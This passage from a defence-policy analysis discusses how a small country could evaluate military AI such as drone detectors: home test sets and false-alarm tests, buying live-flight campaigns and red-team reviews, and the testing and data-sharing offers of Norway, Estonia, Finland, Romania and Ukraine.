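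Smaller countries each need a national test set of correctly labelled recordings from their own radars and cameras. Developers could run their software against it in a secure room but never keep the data. Ukraine protects its data in a similar way at Avengers AI Labs, its defence ministry's platform for training and testing military AI. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that British companies will work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the data, which the ministry anonymises and releases after a delay. Companies use Avengers largely to train their models, but a smaller country would have to forbid training on its test set, because otherwise the scores would soon mean little.

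The evaluators also need to be able to rerun part of a purchased test. If the seller hands over its recordings of the 200 flights, the evaluators can play 40 of them through their own copy of the detector. The alarms should match the seller's almost exactly, since the software and the input are the same. A mismatch suggests that the seller ran another version, used other settings or scored the flights differently.

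If the seller won't share its recordings, the evaluators can fly 40 ordinary drones at home, without jamming, but the number the detector misses will vary by chance. A detector that finds 90 per cent of drones in the long run will miss four of the 40 on average, and will miss eight or more only about one time in 24. Eight misses would therefore suggest that the report overstates the detector's performance or that conditions at home are harder.

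Testing does little good if nobody can stop a bad version. The head evaluator should have legal authority to keep a new version out of service while the old one stays in place. The minister could overrule that decision, but only in writing. The contract should also make payment for an update due only once the ministry accepts it, so that the ministry doesn't pay for software it has refused.

Ukraine has tied purchases to a pass mark, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. (Brave1 is the government's defence technology cluster.) Seven companies brought drones that guide themselves to moving targets. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, pick out a lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company had up to three attempts and passed if it hit the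 target twice. Six passed and were recommended for purchase.

A test like this is quick, and every company faces the same task. But three attempts are too few to show reliably how often a drone will hit. A drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, while one that hits 90 per cent of the time passes in 97 per cent of cases. Ukraine can perhaps accept this uncertainty, because its soldiers will find out within weeks how well the drones work. A country at peace has more time for testing and fewer chances to learn from use, so it should ask for more attempts.

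Suppose, with invented figures, that the five evaluators cost €0.5 million a year, and the test set, computers and secure room another €0.5 million. If four purchased campaigns cost €1.5 million in total, the country spends €2.5 million, about an eighth of the cost of a national test bed.

### What the country of six million should run, buy and share

The cheapest test to do at home is a false-alarm test, because it needs no drones. The ministry records everything its sensors pick up around an airfield for a week, then plays the recording through the old and new versions of the detector. Staff examine only the alarms, which might take one person two days. If the old version gives 100 false alarms and the new one gives 200, the detector has become worse at that airfield. Testing at a foreign range might never have revealed this.

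The recording cannot show how many drones the detector missed, because nobody knows how many flew past. Measuring that requires test flights along known paths, preferably with jamming and the types of drones an enemy uses, and these flights are worth buying.

| Test | Best arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every new version on the national test set | Run at home | It takes hours and uses recordings the ministry may not want to release |
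| False alarms around airfields, ports and power stations | Run at home | No other site has the same surroundings |
| Alarm settings and the crew's response | Run at home | They depend on national rules of engagement |
| Live flights of enemy drone types under jamming | Buy, four campaigns a year | A range costs far more than four campaigns justify |
| Attacks on the model and its training data | Buy, once a year and after large changes | Red teams need practice on many systems |
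| Recordings from other climates, and scoring software | Share with neighbours | Copies are cheap and each country can contribute some |
| Passing tracks to a neighbour's air-defence battery | Share with that neighbour | Both countries' systems have to take part |

The ministry should run its home tests first each quarter. If a version fails on the national test set, the ministry can return it to the developer without wasting a purchased campaign on it. The ministry could then use the booked week to test the version already in service or to record new types of drone.

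Other systems would need a different division. The country should test its radio-transcription software almost entirely at home, because the work needs no test range and no other country has speakers of the language. If the ministry acquired enough AI systems to need dozens of live campaigns a year, it would approach the break-even figure of about 63 and should reconsider a joint test bed.

### What Norway, Estonia, Finland and Romania offer

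Small countries can also host allies' tests for payment. Norway, which has about 5.6 million people, offers its coast and waters. DOT&E describes two arrangements with the United States, though neither is for evaluating AI. The first allowed the United States to test two missiles from its Over-the-Horizon Weapon System at the Andøya Test Center in northern Norway between April 2024 and April 2026. The second, which lasts until September 2027, provides for three sea trials of American ocean sensors aboard a Norwegian defence ministry vessel. Both are reciprocal-use arrangements, so the United States has to pay Norway's direct costs, but DOT&E gives no prices.

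Estonia has only about 1.4 million people and specialises in cyber ranges, which need little land. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which teams can attack and defend without harming real systems. Estonia's defence ministry founded CR14, a range in Tallinn that offers exercises, training, testing and validation, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *CR14 Foundation Estonia*. Fiorenza's *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025* reports that about 200 people in Tallinn and more than 1,000 elsewhere took part in a NATO exercise run from CR14 in 2025. It also reports that CR14 is the only cyber centre that NATO has accredited, up to the level of NATO Secret.

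CR14 has several sources of money. The Estonian economics ministry supported a training platform there for smaller companies, according to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Open Cyber Range*. The European Space Agency is backing a range on the site for space systems. *Via Satellite* (2025) reported that this range was expected to open in 2026.

Foreign companies use CR14 too. Goldilock, a British start-up in the DIANA programme, used it to test a device that cuts vital equipment off from a network during an attack. DIANA's chief operating officer called such a test a "stamp of approval" (Çıtak, 2025, *NATO's DIANA program brings startups into the future of defense*). Companies in the programme received €100,000 each at the time, but it is not clear who paid for this trial.

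There is less evidence that CR14 evaluates AI. Its ranges host Crossed Swords, an exercise organised by a separate body, NATO's cyber defence centre of excellence (CCDCOE). Kovacs (2026) reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that the 2026 exercise included AI agents, but its purpose was to train people. CR14 also coordinates CITADEL Range, a €60 million European Defence Fund project with 36 partners in 19 EU countries. According to KIOS's *CITADEL Range*, the partners will develop seven tools that connect existing cyber ranges through a common protocol instead of building new ones. CybExer, the Estonian company that leads the project's AI work, says the exercises will let armed forces test AI before they depend on it, but so far this testing is only planned.

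A cyber range would suit such tests well because staff could reset the network and launch exactly the same attack against two versions of a program that detects intruders. No outdoor range can reproduce drone flights and weather that exactly.

Finland's offer is broader. VTT, the country's technical research centre, runs two DIANA test centres for 6G, quantum technology, space technology and secure data transmission. Nordic Defence Sector reported that Millog, a Finnish defence company, is adding physical and digital sites that imitate operational conditions. Companies can use these sites to check products against defence requirements. Nordic Defence Sector does not mention AI among the test centres' subjects or say who pays for the new sites. DIANA's centres normally charge users a fee.

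VTT also has a drone test centre in Oulu, where it has run tests with TNO, a Dutch research organisation. That site might be more useful to a maker of drone detectors than the quantum laboratory, provided the maker brought its own test data.

Romania, a larger country of about 19 million, is at an earlier stage. DIANA's board approved a 2027 budget that includes five new Romanian centres to assess technologies with both civilian and military uses, according to Romania Insider's *Romania strengthens position in NATO's innovation network* (2026). The June 2026 announcement did not give the amount, explain what each centre would test or mention AI, and it described more administrative steps before the centres open. They should not count as AI test capacity until they publish what they can do. Romania already has one AI centre in the network, at the Polytechnic University of Bucharest.

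### Ukraine's tests at the front

Ukraine shows how much a country can gain by selling something that richer allies lack, though it is not itself a small country. In the summer of 2025, Brave1 launched Test in Ukraine, a scheme for foreign companies. According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*, companies can run a trial themselves or hand over the product and receive a report on its performance with comments from soldiers. The first customer, the German company Diehl, tested a ground robot at a brigade's training area. By May 2026, hundreds of companies had applied and dozens were testing, some of them on the battlefield. In July, Brave1 and Airbus (2026) agreed to bring Airbus's defence technology into the scheme.

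Test in Ukraine accepts AI and autonomy software. Innovation Agency Lithuania's *Testing opportunities in Ukraine*, a guide for Lithuanian firms, lists both but gives no price for the scheme. The guide also describes Iron Range, a separate state programme in which experts test prototypes on military ranges and write an official report at no additional charge.

Governments can pay for tests through Brave International, a set of joint grant programmes with partners that include Norway and Lithuania. Ukraine and each partner country contribute equally, and every project must go through Test in Ukraine, according to the news article *Украина запускает новые правила для разработки оружия с партнерами*. The first programmes total more than €100 million. This could be an affordable way for a small country to get its companies' products tested under wartime conditions.

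The pace would suit the country of six million. According to Kohanets, Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, Oleksii Vyskub, said that Ukrainian drones often get updates every three months, and he could name only one Western company ready to work at that speed. A ministry that already retrains its detector every three months should find it easier to keep up than a company that revises its designs after long reviews.

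But a trial at the front is a poor substitute for a controlled one. Testers can't repeat the same attack under the same conditions, and they may not know how many drones went undetected. Russian forces could also capture the equipment and study it. According to the Lithuanian guide, information from the tests may be subject to secrecy or export rules. The country could use a front-line trial to find what its other tests missed, then recreate those conditions on a range.

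Ukraine also shares what it learns from captured weapons through TrophyLab, a portal for studying enemy equipment. By October 2026 its defence ministry had received more than 650 applications to register, nearly 400 of them from foreign companies, according to The Ukrainian Tribune's *Nearly 400 foreign companies apply for access to Ukraine's database* (2026). A test range could use details of a captured drone's shape and materials to choose a realistic target.

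### Sharing battlefield data to train and test AI

In March 2026 Ukraine announced that it would open its battlefield data to allies. According to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026), the data included millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights, and Ukraine wanted AI models to be developed faster in return. In April Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany.

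Britain went further on 24 August, becoming the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers AI Labs. The platform holds about 5 million images and video frames and lets approved companies train and test models (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). More than 30 Ukrainian companies already use it, and up to 12 British ones will join them (RBC-Ukraine, *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform*).

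In return, Britain is mostly offering help rather than money. In *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, the UK government promised help from British universities, researchers and technology companies. Britain also let the missile company MBDA release classified information on British parts of the SCALP missile so that Ukraine could assemble the missile. DroneXL (2026) treated that as part of what Britain gave in exchange. The British government mentioned the two decisions together but did not say that one was made in return for the other.

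AI evaluation is clearly part of this offer, but there is little public evidence about results. The Ukrainian defence ministry has said that systems trained on the data help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. That figure measures recall, the share of real targets found, and without the number of false alarms it does not show whether soldiers can rely on the system.

The country of six million could benefit from the sensor data, which cover Shahed attack drones and reconnaissance drones. But Ukraine releases data after a delay, and drones change within months. A front line also has different birds, buildings and air traffic from a civilian airport. The data would therefore supplement the national test set but not replace it. A customer should also ask Ukraine to reserve some recordings for testing only.

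### Whether a speciality brings influence

Estonia offers the best evidence that specialising can bring influence. Its CR14 coordinates CITADEL Range, so it can help shape the protocol that other countries' cyber ranges will use. A customer, or one of 30 owners of similar laboratories, would have much less say. Ukraine has gained research help and joint funding, and its partners come to it for tests. Andøya is weaker evidence, because the public record shows only that the United States arranged to use the site.

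A speciality stays valuable only if it is hard to copy. Norway's coast is unlikely to lose its appeal, and a secret-level accreditation takes time to earn. Ukraine's data are valuable because soldiers keep adding to them, so they will become less useful for testing against current threats once the fighting stops. A general technology laboratory is in a weaker position in a network of more than 200 centres.

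Even a successful seller depends on others. The United States tests missiles in Norway, but a missile site cannot replace a red team for AI. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that Brave1's Dataroom, where Ukrainian firms train and validate algorithms, runs on software from the American company Palantir. Selling something an ally needs can make a refusal less likely, but only while the need lasts.

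A small country can reduce the risk by trading tests directly. The country of six million could offer two neighbours a week each at one of its harbours, in return for a week at an inland range and a week with a red team. Five Nordic and Estonian research institutes, including VTT and Sweden's RISE, have formed an alliance, RTO4DEF, that coordinates their test sites, according to Nordic Defence Sector. Such an alliance could match these offers and keep the partners from building duplicate facilities.

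The trades should be in writing, with dates and a cash price in case one side cannot provide its week. The country should also keep its five evaluators even if the harbour becomes popular. If it moved them all to serving foreign customers, it could no longer judge the tests it buys.
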